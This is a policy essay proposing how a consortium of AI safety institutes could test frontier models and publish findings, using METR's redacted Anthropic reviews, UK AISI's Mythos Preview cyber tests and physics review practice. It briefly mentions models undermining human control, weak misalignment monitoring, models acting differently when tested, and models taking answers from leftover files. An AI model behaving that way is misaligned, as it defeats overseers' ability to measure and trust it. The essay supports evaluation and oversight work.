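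### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the most informative public example of these rights in use. METR depends on developers in some of the same ways as a government institute does. It is funded by donations, but it acknowledges that the companies it assesses have provided access and tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage). It says it discloses conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

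Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed this at the top of its post and later gave a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

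So readers know roughly how much is missing and why, but they have to take the estimate largely on trust. Another expert with the same files might have reached a different figure, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR's own staff may not all have agreed, because *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate to "most" of those who worked on the assessment.

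Some weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in general against relying on opaque judgement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could simply confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This seems right, and it explains why the comparison with financial auditing is misleading. Investors can rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the ledgers partly because auditors follow publicly known rules, and METR had no such rules to apply.

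Still, without the redaction right METR might have had no access, leaving the public with only Anthropic's version. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what the public would have missed. It appeared the same day under the same redaction terms, and METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

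METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public text could not have found the difference in wording. Anthropic could presumably have redacted the comparison as non-public information, but apparently chose not to.

METR had gone further in one respect on 20 October, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed, though mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and disclosed that examples missing from the public version had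 led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This told readers whether the missing examples were reassuring or alarming, which a note saying only that the redactions were important would not have done.

One sentence is sometimes enough to explain redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says at the top that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the companies was important to the conclusions.

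METR has also shown what changes during a review. In March 2026 it assessed a February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version from early March. It published both reviews, each with an appendix on how the two differed. METR did the same in May with a report on automated research. A consortium could similarly list the changes it made after the developer's comments, so readers could see whether a correction had fixed a number or weakened a warning.

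In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic still gave METR extensive internal data for the assessments it published that autumn. This is some evidence that criticism need not end access, but it concerns only one company, which may gain credibility from tolerating a critic.

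A consortium could improve on METR's position by having two institutes read the full evidence, if the developer agrees. Each could write down its conclusion before hearing the other's, and the joint report could print both. Readers still could not check the evidence themselves, but they would learn whether two teams had independently reached the same conclusion.

### Terms to agree before testing

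Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" is too broad for a government institute to copy. The result of a test on an unreleased model is non-public, so a developer with that right could delete the finding. It is fair for a developer to control the internal documents it supplies, but it should not control the institutes' measurements. The terms below follow that division.

1. The developer has ten working days to comment on the draft. If it does not reply, the consortium may go ahead. The consortium decides which comments to accept and publishes a list of the changes it made in response.
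2. The developer may remove trade secrets from information that it supplied in confidence. It may ask for the removal of any other detail that would help an attacker, and the consortium decides. With each request the developer gives a reason and says whether a government asked for the cut.
3. The consortium marks every redaction where it occurs in the text. It says whether a conclusion depends on the missing material and, if so, whether that material made the testers more concerned or less.
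4. The developer may not change or block a conclusion, including a conclusion that the model has a dangerous capability or that its safeguards failed. The agreement sets a final publication date that applies even if the developer has not released the model.
5. If the developer or a government withdraws or restricts access, the consortium publishes a notice when the model is released, or on the final publication date if that comes first. The notice lists the tests that the institutes completed and those they could not run, and says who ended the access and what reason they gave, if any. The consortium may still publish the results it already has, on the same terms.

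The number of days in the first clause is a matter of judgement, but ten working days should be enough to check the settings and figures in a technical report. A developer that needs longer to repair something can ask for that separately. The third clause will sometimes be hard to follow, because some redactions are hard to describe, as METR found. The consortium can then at least say that the redaction exists and that a conclusion depends on it.

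The fifth clause would have been useful in September. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper, and commentators had to guess at the reasons. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent", while others took it as a sign that the US government now treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A routine notice would have supplied the basic facts without accusing anyone. Such notices would work best if the consortium published one for every major model, including those it had tested in full, because a notice published only after a quarrel would look like retaliation.

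The clause covers only models that the agreement includes, so a developer that signs for one model at a time can avoid the clause by not offering the next model. An agreement covering all the developer's major models over, say, two years would prevent this. The developer could still withdraw, but it would have to break a commitment, and readers would find out.

Some developers will refuse these terms. Refusing is easy if each institute negotiates alone, because a company can give model access to whichever one asks for least. RUSI describes the same weakness among companies, which face government pressure one at a time when they lack a common standard. If ten institutes had identical terms, developers would find it harder to play them off against one another. The American institute would have to hold to those terms too, though it needs them least, because its government already has its own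 preview arrangement.

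## Checking that a finding is sound enough to publish

A developer that reads a draft will mostly point out errors that make its model look bad. The consortium has to find the other errors itself, and physicists have two main methods for doing this.

In a blind analysis, the analysts decide how to select, correct and count their data before they can see the result. In one version, a colleague adds a secret number to every measurement and removes it only when everyone has accepted the method. This helps because even honest people look hard for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop looking when it seems right, so the mistakes that remain tend to favour what they expected.

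In an independent replication, another team tests the same claim with its own equipment and methods. This guards against errors only in the parts of the work that the two teams do differently.

### A fake signal and four separate images

In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly moved the mirrors in their detectors to imitate a passing gravitational wave. The analysts had agreed in advance that someone might plant one or more fake signals during the run, or none, and that a sealed envelope would keep the answer from them until they had finished. LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* reports that scientists on duty noticed the signal almost at once and alerted partner telescopes, and that teams spent months looking for other explanations.

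*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how analysts estimated how often noise alone would produce such a match between detectors. They shifted one detector's data in time against the other's by more than a wave needs to travel between the sites, so any remaining match had to be a coincidence. From a hundred such shifts, they could conclude only that coincidences as strong as the signal happened less than once in 23 years. They then tried every shift in five-second steps over four months of data, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation, and found five coincidences at least as strong as the signal, or one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, they multiplied this rate by six, which gave about one in 7,000 years.

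A separate detection committee rechecked the work. The collaborations drafted a paper announcing evidence of the first direct detection and voted unanimously that it was ready. On 14 March 2011, six months after the signal appeared, they opened the envelope in front of about 300 people and learned that the signal was fake.

In a later talk, LIGO (2017) explained that the uncertainty was useful because it made both people who hoped for a Nobel Prize and people who assumed the signal was planted consider that they might be wrong. The exercise also exposed a mistake by the organisers. They had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star, but they had used old software with two bugs. As a result, the draft described two black holes, and the position in the sky was wrong too.

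An important limit of the exercise is that the correct decision was to accept the signal. It showed that the collaborations could recognise a realistic signal, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have rejected a convincing error.

A consortium of safety institutes could test whether its members catch two faults that the Network's best-practice document lists among the common problems of automated testing. Neither test would require a dangerous model. In the first, one member could add a run to a batch of logs in which the model found the answer in a file the testers had left behind, and see whether the reviewers notice. In the second, it could give its partners a badly configured copy of a model and see whether anyone questions the low scores.

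The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world, published the first image of a black hole in April 2019. Turning its sparse measurements into a picture takes many judgement calls, and astronomers who expected a ring might have steered the software towards one. So in 2018 the collaboration divided its imaging specialists into four teams, two using the traditional method and two using newer ones, which worked for about seven weeks without comparing results. When they met, all four had a ring that was brighter on its southern side. The collaboration then ran its software on simulated objects, including discs with no hole, to check that the software did not produce rings where there were none.

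All four teams used the same observations, so a fault in the data could have misled them all. Safety institutes will often be in this position, because only one of them may have access to an unreleased model. A second institute can still interpret the logs separately, which would catch a misreading of what the model did, but probably not a fault in how the developer had set the model up.

### Two errors that passed internal review

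OPERA was a neutrino detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, 730 km from CERN. On 23 September 2011 its members announced that neutrinos from CERN were arriving about 61 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported 16,111 neutrino events and a distance measured to within 20 cm. Swiss and German metrology institutes had calibrated or checked the clocks that linked the two sites. The effect was about six times the combined uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds, but some members still kept their names off the paper.

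The fault was in a part that nobody had recently checked, the connector on an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal from the surface to the underground detector. The connector had not been fully screwed in since around August 2008. Less light got through, so the electronics at the far end took longer to reach the voltage that triggered the detector's clock. The clock ran about 73 nanoseconds late, which made the neutrinos look early. A second fault, a slight drift in the clock, had the opposite effect and hid part of the first.

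In *OPERA* (2012), the physicist Matt Strassler reconstructed how the team missed this. It had last measured the fibre's delay in 2007. After the announcement, it began by rechecking the data analysis and the relativity calculations. Outsiders could ask about those too, but they could not have guessed that a connector was badly fitted. In October and November the team repeated the experiment with much shorter pulses and got the same result from twenty neutrinos. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012) includes a statement from that November that the test confirmed the accuracy of the timing, although the test had used the same fibre.

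The team measured the fibre again in early December and found the discrepancy almost immediately. Cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD, showed when the fault had begun and ended. In March 2012 another neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, reported seven neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. Strassler notes that ICARUS was only partly independent, because it had benefited from OPERA's work on distance and timing, but that its own timing system made it independent enough to check OPERA's result. On 8 June, eight and a half months after the original claim, four experiments reported speeds consistent with that of light. OPERA's corrected result had the neutrinos arriving 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the margin of error.

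OPERA had called its result an anomaly and asked others to check it, which probably limited the damage. But it was slower to share its doubts. CERN first mentioned the connector publicly on 23 February, eleven weeks after the team had found the discrepancy. A consortium should announce a suspected fault in a published finding when it discovers the fault, even if explaining it will take longer.

The BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole worked properly. On 17 March 2014 its team announced that it had found a swirling pattern in the polarisation of the oldest light in the universe, and attributed it to gravitational waves from the first instants after the Big Bang. The team measured the strength of these waves, a ratio known as *r*, at 0.20, and put the result seven standard deviations from zero.

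The internal checks for instrument faults were thorough, and the pattern was real. But dust in our galaxy can produce a similar pattern. Astronomers can tell the two apart by observing at several frequencies, because dust stands out more at higher ones. BICEP2 had observed only at 150 GHz. Its team had estimated the dust from models, one of which relied on an image from a conference slide by the Planck satellite team. Early data from the Keck Array, a newer telescope at the same site, agreed with BICEP2, but those data were also taken at 150 GHz.

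By May the physicists Raphael Flauger, Colin Hill and David Spergel had argued that dust might account for the whole signal. Planck's measurements at a higher frequency, published in September, supported their argument. The BICEP2 and Planck teams then combined their data. On 30 January 2015, ten and a half months after the BICEP2 announcement, they reported no significant evidence of gravitational waves, with *r* below 0.12 at 95% confidence.

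Better statistics would not have fixed either result. A six- or seven-sigma figure accounts only for random variation and the other errors the team thought to include. Each team also had a repeat measurement that agreed with its first, because both measurements had the same flaw.

AI testers can make the same kind of mistake as BICEP2 when a model succeeds at a task for a reason they have not considered, such as having seen the solution during training. The remedy, as with observing at a second frequency, is to change something that matters under only one of the explanations. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the testers can rebuild the network with new passwords and a different layout. A model that was relying on memory should then do much worse.

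### What three successes in ten can support

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports on a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The hardest test the model passed was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

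One successful attempt is enough to show that a model *can* complete an attack, as long as the success is genuine. Someone has to read the full log and confirm that the model broke in without help from a tester or a solution left in the test environment. Failed attempts don't count against the claim. The number of prompts the testers tried first doesn't matter either, since anyone with the log can inspect the success directly.

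A claim about *how often* the model succeeds needs much more. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, and the Wilson interval suits small numbers of attempts. It contains every true success rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the observed share *p̂* in *n* attempts, meaning every *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 3 successes in 10, *p̂* is 0.3 and the interval for the model's true success rate on this test runs from about 11% to 60%. UK AISI did not publish this interval, but readers can calculate it from the counts it did publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's institute, proposes that almost all evaluations should include an interval. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the interval is 74% to 89%.

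More attempts would narrow the range, but slowly. With 24 successes in 80 attempts, the interval would still run from 21% to 41%, and each attempt at "The Last Ones" could use up to 100 million tokens. The interval also applies only to this simulated network, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ten attempts on one network are weak evidence of how the model would do on ten different ones.

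The wide interval matters less for judging the danger than it might seem, because an attacker can often try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give about a 69% chance of at least one success if the true rate were only 11%, and a 97% chance if it were 30%. But a failed first attempt against a real company might alert someone.

The interval matters more when people compare models. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model, had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of that on its own, because if both versions had the same true success rate,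 a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen benchmarks, also found the newer version much stronger. Together, these results are good evidence that the model gained new capabilities.

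Epoch AI also found that people who disagreed about Mythos Preview were sometimes talking about different versions. Anthropic's partners had received the stronger version on 7 April, so the institute's first results described a weaker model than the one already in use. A report should therefore identify the exact checkpoint. If the developer is about to release a later one, the institute should repeat the tests on it or warn that the results may be too low.

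### Why failure to find a capability proves little

Testers can easily underestimate a model because its results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out its best performance with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. For example, unsuitable settings lowered the Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3. UK AISI reported a similar case in its May post. It normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but was less reliable on the other. Without the limit, it solved all six every time.

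Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", so even with that generous budget, the test didn't show the most it could do. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

In April the model failed at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI sensibly warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer checkpoint succeeded a few weeks later, which shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date.

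A model can fail every attempt by chance and still have the capability. According to Epoch AI, all the other models scored 0 out of 10 on "Cooling Tower", but the Wilson interval for that score includes success rates of up to 28%. Ruling out a success rate of 5% would take about 60 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to one version of the model under one set of conditions. Also, no number of failures makes up for poor elicitation. Institutes should therefore write that they did not find a capability and say how hard they looked, rather than that the model lacks it.

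### Two institutes with one test harness

A test harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result. The Network's best-practice document recommends common frameworks such as Inspect because they reduce programming errors and help others to repeat a test. This is good advice for everyday work, but when two institutes run the same tasks through the same harness, a fault in the tasks or the harness can affect both results. OPERA had roughly this problem when it repeated its measurement with the same fibre.

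The second run has some value because it turns 10 attempts into 20 and would reveal whether the first institute had been lucky. But if the harness counts a failed attack as a success, both institutes will report the same wrong number, and their agreement will make readers more confident in it. The software fault in the Network's 2024 pilot was discovered only because the teams' scores disagreed.

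For an important finding, the second institute should write its own scoring code and use its own agent set-up, on a modified version of the task. It can keep the same log format to make comparison easier. If both institutes reach the model through the developer's servers, a fault in those servers could still distort both sets of results. The best-practice document suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This would catch some of these faults.

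Few members of the Network can currently do all this. The others can help by reading logs, which takes expertise but much less computing power. The report should then say that these members checked the interpretation but did not repeat the test.

### Evidence levels

The amount of checking should depend on what the report claims. Four levels would probably be enough.

| Level | What the report may claim | What the consortium needs first |
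|---|---|---|
| Observed | The model did this at least once, under stated conditions | The full log of a success, the exact model version, and a reader from another institute who has ruled out shortcuts |
| Measured | The model did this in so many attempts out of so many, with an interval | A number of attempts, a token budget and scoring rules fixed in advance, and an account of every run left out |
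| Replicated | The result does not depend on one institute's set-up | A compatible result from a second institute with its own harness and a modified task |
| Not found | The testers did not draw out this capability with this much effort | Two teams that worked separately on elicitation, and budgets raised until scores stopped improving |

Blind analysis helps most with findings at the "Measured" level. Elicitation requires testers to adjust their instructions until the model performs well, which seems to conflict with blind analysis, so they usually adjust on one set of tasks and report the score on another. The best-practice document suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, and says that evaluators should not look at the second set while tuning. Graders can also work without knowing which model wrote the answers. None of this is possible with a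 single large simulation like "The Last Ones", so testers there have to fix their settings before the attempts that count.

By these standards, UK AISI's April result would qualify as "observed" once another institute had read one of the successful logs. To qualify as "measured", it would need an interval and settings fixed in advance. The institute cautiously concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The claim about weakly defended networks goes slightly beyond the evidence from one simulated network, but it seems a reasonable inference.

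One objection is that replication takes time, and if the danger is real, waiting may do more harm than an occasional error. LIGO's review took six months. UK AISI tested a stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview within about five weeks of the model's announcement, so a finding held for a review as long as LIGO's might describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

This is a good argument against requiring replication for every finding, but not against checking. Reading one log carefully should take only days, after which the consortium can publish at the "observed" level and say that replication is under way. The second institute could have the same ten working days that the developer has for its comments. If it hasn't finished by then, the consortium publishes the report without its result and adds the result later. Even this will sometimes be too slow, and the consortium may have to issue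 a warning before anyone has replicated the finding.

If a consortium skips the first check, announces a dangerous capability, and then discovers that the model had copied the answer from a leftover file, it will find it harder to get anyone to act on its next warning. The OPERA collaboration could ask physicists around the world to look for its mistake, but safety institutes cannot post a working attack online and invite comments. Their own members therefore have to do most of that checking before publication.

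## Running the review among all members

ATLAS and LIGO show a paper to their whole membership before they publish it in the collaboration's name. This review lets thousands of people look for mistakes, but it also lets them delay the paper. Ten safety institutes have far fewer readers, but some may have to consult a ministry before they answer, so their review could take just as long.

### How ATLAS approves a paper

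*A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes how the ATLAS collaboration produces a journal paper. The process starts before drafting, with a launch phase called Phase 0, in which the collaboration forms an analysis team, identifies the coordinators who will oversee it and sets up an editorial board. The team states its physics goals, and the proposal needs approval, so a badly conceived paper can be stopped before anyone spends months writing it.

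The editorial board has the broadest power to stop a paper. It reviews the analysis and its supporting documents, enforces the collaboration's policies, and decides whether the work is worth publishing in its proposed form.

The draft then goes to all members in a first circulation. Their comments and the board's are discussed at an approval meeting, where the draft must be approved before it can go further. Members see the revised text in a second circulation. A closure meeting follows, after which nobody can change the wording.

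Two people can still refuse the finished ATLAS paper. The chair of the publication committee signs first. The spokesperson, who is responsible for the scientific quality of everything ATLAS publishes, then does a final review and signs or has a delegate sign. A CERN committee usually also approves papers from CERN's experiments, which CERN estimates will take a week, or two days on a rapid route.

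*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that particle physicists have usually reviewed a result several times before most members see it. They then keep circulating it until the members reach consensus.

### How LIGO does it

Under the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's 2018 policy, a committee chose reviewers based on their expertise and how few reviews they had already done. It encouraged them to finish in 7 days and set a strict limit of 14. Every member could read the draft on a protected website and had two weeks to comment if the paper was to carry the full author list. When reviewers disagreed with the authors or with one another, the spokesperson decided or called a vote of the council, or of the executive committee acting on the council's behalf.

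By August 2023 the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2023) had separate procedures for papers with short author lists and papers by the full collaboration. The 7-day and 14-day limits and the rule on disputes now appear under the procedure for short author lists. A full-collaboration paper needs the council's approval before the writing starts, and then circulates three times for at least a week each time. Freise, Tanner and colleagues (2026) filed a newer version of *Policies and Procedures of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration* in September 2026, so some details may have changed.

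The first of the three circulations is to settle the scope, and the draft may still have gaps. The second includes complete results and a presentation to the whole collaboration. Before the last one, a results team must confirm that it has validated every result and figure, and the editorial board must confirm that the paper presents them properly. The management team then has a week to respond and can demand revisions. In the last circulation, members should raise only serious errors and mistakes in the author list.

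Editorial board reviewers grade their comments, from weakest to strongest, as "we suggest", "we recommend", "we urge" or "we insist", and must talk to one another before using the last two. Authors can therefore tell a matter of taste from an objection that could hold up the paper.

Under a draft section of the 2023 rules, if a member privately asks the authors for a substantial change, the request must go on the list of issues that the whole collaboration can see. The stated aim is "No back-door channels for certain collaboration members". A consortium of government bodies needs this rule more than physicists do, because its members answer to ministers. If an official calls the testing institute to ask for a softer paragraph, the request should be filed with everyone else's comments and labelled with the official's department.

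### How long it takes

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *New LSC Review Procedures* (2007) set out a timetable of about six weeks, plus the wait for a monthly committee meeting, before an observational paper went online for outside comment. The 2023 rules imply a minimum of about four weeks.

Real papers take longer. A LIGO member who blogs as cplberry (2016) recorded the dates for one that contained no new science, a guide for astronomers on when the detectors would run and how well they could locate a source. The collaboration agreed in March 2015 to send the paper to internal review. Setting up the review took until July, and the five reviewers sent their first comments at the end of August. After half a dozen drafts they were satisfied, and the paper went to all members on 20 October. The final sign-off came on 21 December, about nine months after the decision to review it.

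The first detection of gravitational waves came in the middle of this, on 14 September, and drew members away from the guide. The paper announcing the detection appeared in February 2016, five months after the event, although it had at least one extra layer of review and drew so many comments that its editors handled them with bug-tracking software. Close scrutiny can therefore be fairly quick when a collaboration gives it priority. Much of the nine months spent on the guide was time waiting for people to start.

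CMS, the other large experiment at the collider, has similar delays. Its paper on a rare process that produces three heavy particles spent four months in review, according to Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper*. In 2024 a CMS team submitted a paper about ten weeks after first presenting the result at a conference. MIT's *Fast CMS submission for publication* (2024) calls this "really fast" and says the collider's big collaborations have struggled to publish quickly in recent years. The lead analyst had served on a CMS task force on speeding up publication.

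Members have mixed feelings about the burden of review. ATLAS (2020) called its approval process "long and sometimes painful", and acknowledged that it can outlast a young researcher's contract and may discourage people from trying unfamiliar methods. ATLAS releases some results earlier as conference notes. cplberry complained of bureaucracy and politics, but also slept better because of the oversight, since a mistake by cplberry could have put six wrong numbers in the discovery paper's abstract.

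Wide review can also catch problems that experts miss. When the three-particle paper went to all of CMS, colleagues outside the specialty pointed out a misleading conclusion that readers could draw from the results. The authors had not considered this, and rewrote the paper to prevent it. This is a good reason to show an AI report to institutes that took no part in the test. Their staff are closer to the officials and journalists who will read it, and more likely to notice that "completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts" sounds like a 30% chance of breaking into any company.

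Safety institutes are government offices, so the best evidence on how quickly they could review papers may come from another government science agency. In *Transforming the Process of Scientific Manuscript Development and Review at CDC*, Zhu, Ortega and colleagues measured how long the American public health agency took to clear its scientists' papers. The median was 22 working days for 2,519 manuscripts in the year to July 2021. Half of the manuscripts went through six or more reviewers one after another, and one author had a paper sent back 15 times. When clearance took more than 30 working days, authors had the manuscript for 61% of the time, so deadlines for reviewers alone would not have covered most of the delay.

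During 2022 the agency introduced several changes, including automatic alerts to late reviewers and authors. The monthly median clearance time fell from 25 working days in January to 12 in December, and the slowest quarter of papers sped up sharply in February, when the alerts began. The alerts probably helped, though Zhu and colleagues could not isolate their effect. They also could not say whether the whole process had become shorter, because they measured only formal clearance, and some offices had started reviewing papers outside the system to keep the official count low. A consortium that counts only from the submission of a draft would encourage its members to do the same, so it should also record the day testing ended.

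### A public list of unfinished reports

The 2018 LIGO policy required a public database of papers under review, listing each paper's title, authors, date and time of submission, and the date its review finished. The 2023 rules repeat this requirement only for papers with short author lists. For full-collaboration papers, the draft section instead defines a set of states, including "setaside", which means that the paper is unfinished and nobody is still working on it.

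LIGO's policy gives no reason for the database, which may have been meant only for record-keeping. In a consortium of safety institutes, it would make a finding hard to suppress. Suppose an institute submits a report on 2 March, the deadline passes, and in June the entry still has no completion date. A journalist or a member of parliament would learn from the entry that the report is overdue, and could ask who is holding it and why.

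British policy currently leaves them in that position. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that the institute aims to publish results where possible. UK AISI publishes a good deal, but if no report on a model appears, an outsider cannot tell whether the institute never had the model, tested it but has not yet written up the results, or found something that somebody wanted withheld.

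The minister's reasons for not naming models are decent, because rivals who learn that a government is testing an unreleased model could work out when to expect a launch. The same reasons are much weaker grounds for hiding that a report exists. A register can list each test's number, type (such as "cyber, unreleased model"), dates and current state. The register's keeper can add the model's name on release or on the final publication date in the developer's agreement, whichever comes first. If the keeper publishes new entries in monthly batches, the dates will reveal little about any one company's plans.

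Several details would decide whether such a register worked:

- The entry has to open when testing starts. LIGO lists a paper when its authors submit it, so a finding that nobody writes up never appears.
- Every test needs an entry, whatever the result, so that readers cannot infer an alarming finding from the entry itself.
- An entry can close only as "published", "merged with another report" or "set aside". For a report that is set aside, the register gives the reason and the testing institute can add a comment.
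- Somebody other than the testing institute keeps the register. The United Kingdom coordinates the Network and has led much of its testing, so another member should keep the entries for British-led work.

The keeper could also publish a digital fingerprint of each sealed entry, computed from the model's name, the other hidden details and a long random string. When the name becomes public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has changed the entry. The random string stops outsiders from working out the name earlier by trying every likely model.

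A register would make delay visible, which is probably as much as sovereign governments will accept. It would not force anyone to publish, and it would not reveal a test that two institutes ran privately and agreed to keep secret.

### A calendar for ten institutes

The calendar below takes four weeks from the first full draft. It assumes the members have already settled the names, because setting up the review delayed LIGO's guide by about four months.

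| Working day | What happens | What can stop the report |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | The register entry opens. Members name three reviewers, a signatory, a deputy and one contact in each institute | Nothing yet |
| 0 | The testing institute submits the draft and logs | Nothing yet |
| 1–3 | Reviewers trace each headline claim to the logs | Reviewers return a draft whose claims they cannot trace |
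| 4–13 | All members comment once, the developer checks the facts, and a second institute tries to replicate the finding | A specific objection to the evidence, until someone has answered it |
| 14–17 | The testing institute revises the draft and lists its changes | A fault that requires new tests |
| 18–19 | Reviewers and authors read the final text together | An error introduced in the revision |
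| 20 | The signatory signs | A written refusal with reasons |

The three reviewers should come from outside the testing institute, and preferably not all from the developer's home country. One needs to be able to read agent logs. Another should be a non-specialist, an idea taken from the rules of LIGO's partner Virgo (Fafone and Passaquieti, 2017, *Publication and Presentation Rules*). Virgo appoints up to two referees per paper and considers a non-expert generally the better judge of whether the presentation is clear. The reviewers see the full logs, while the draft that goes to all ten institutes can leave out working attack details. If the developer has admitted only two institutes, the one that did less of the testing supplies the reviewers.

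Allowing ten working days for comments matches LIGO's old two-week period. It also fits the American health agency's experience, where a manuscript that needed clearance from a second centre spent a median of nine working days there. Members all review the paper at the same time, because waiting for one reviewer to finish before the next could start was among the main causes of delay at that agency.

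Each institute should send one reply. Under CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*, members of CERN's own group in CMS discuss a draft together, and the group leader edits their comments into a single review before it goes to the authors. Safety institutes can reduce LIGO's four grades to two, "suggestion" and "must change". A "must change" comment should identify the passage, explain what is wrong with it and come from the institute's director, so that one zealous analyst cannot delay publication for nine other governments.

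An institute that has not replied by day 13 counts as having raised no objection. Without this rule, a government that dislikes a finding can block it by never answering. Virgo has a similar rule for conference talks, where a proposal from its editorial board counts as approved unless the steering committee objects within a week. Large collaborations do something similar with papers. A CMS draft might draw comments from hundreds of its roughly 3,000 authors while the rest stay silent.

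An institute may miss a draft because of a holiday or a slow translation, and then be associated with a claim it never read. The review period should start only once the delivery log shows that both the contact and a named substitute have the draft, and it should exclude holiday periods that members registered in advance. If an institute does not reply by the deadline, the consortium can still publish, but the report should list which institutes reviewed the draft and which did not reply, so that readers do not assume the silent institutes endorse the finding.

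Silence should not count as approval at the last step, because someone has to be accountable for the report, as the spokesperson is at ATLAS. If the signatory has not acted five working days after the deadline, the decision passes to the deputy, and the register shows the delay.

A four-week review will sometimes be too long. For Kimi K3, it would have ended more than two weeks after the planned release of the weights, whereas the British and American institutes published in five working days. Virgo's spokesperson can start an urgent procedure for such cases on a coordinator's recommendation, and referees and members must then answer faster. A consortium could similarly cut its whole review to five working days, including two for members' comments, as long as the report states that the review was shortened. The developer's right to ten days would not prevent this when the model is already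 public and the institutes tested it without special access.

### What to leave out

The most dangerous practice a consortium could copy from physics is the ATLAS editorial board's power to decide whether a study is worth publishing. In physics, this power mostly spares people from dull or half-finished papers. Among governments, it would let members drop an embarrassing finding by calling it uninteresting. Reviewers should judge only whether the evidence supports the claims. The decision to test includes the decision to write a report, so the consortium also doesn't need a council like LIGO's to approve each paper.

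The consortium can also drop the second and third circulations. LIGO uses its last circulation partly to let people join or leave an author list of more than a thousand names, but ten institutes can settle their list by email. More rounds would also do little to prevent the worst errors, since another reading of the OPERA team's draft would not have revealed the loose connector. The time is better spent on a test by a second institute. However, if the revision changes a headline finding, members should have three working days to review the new version.

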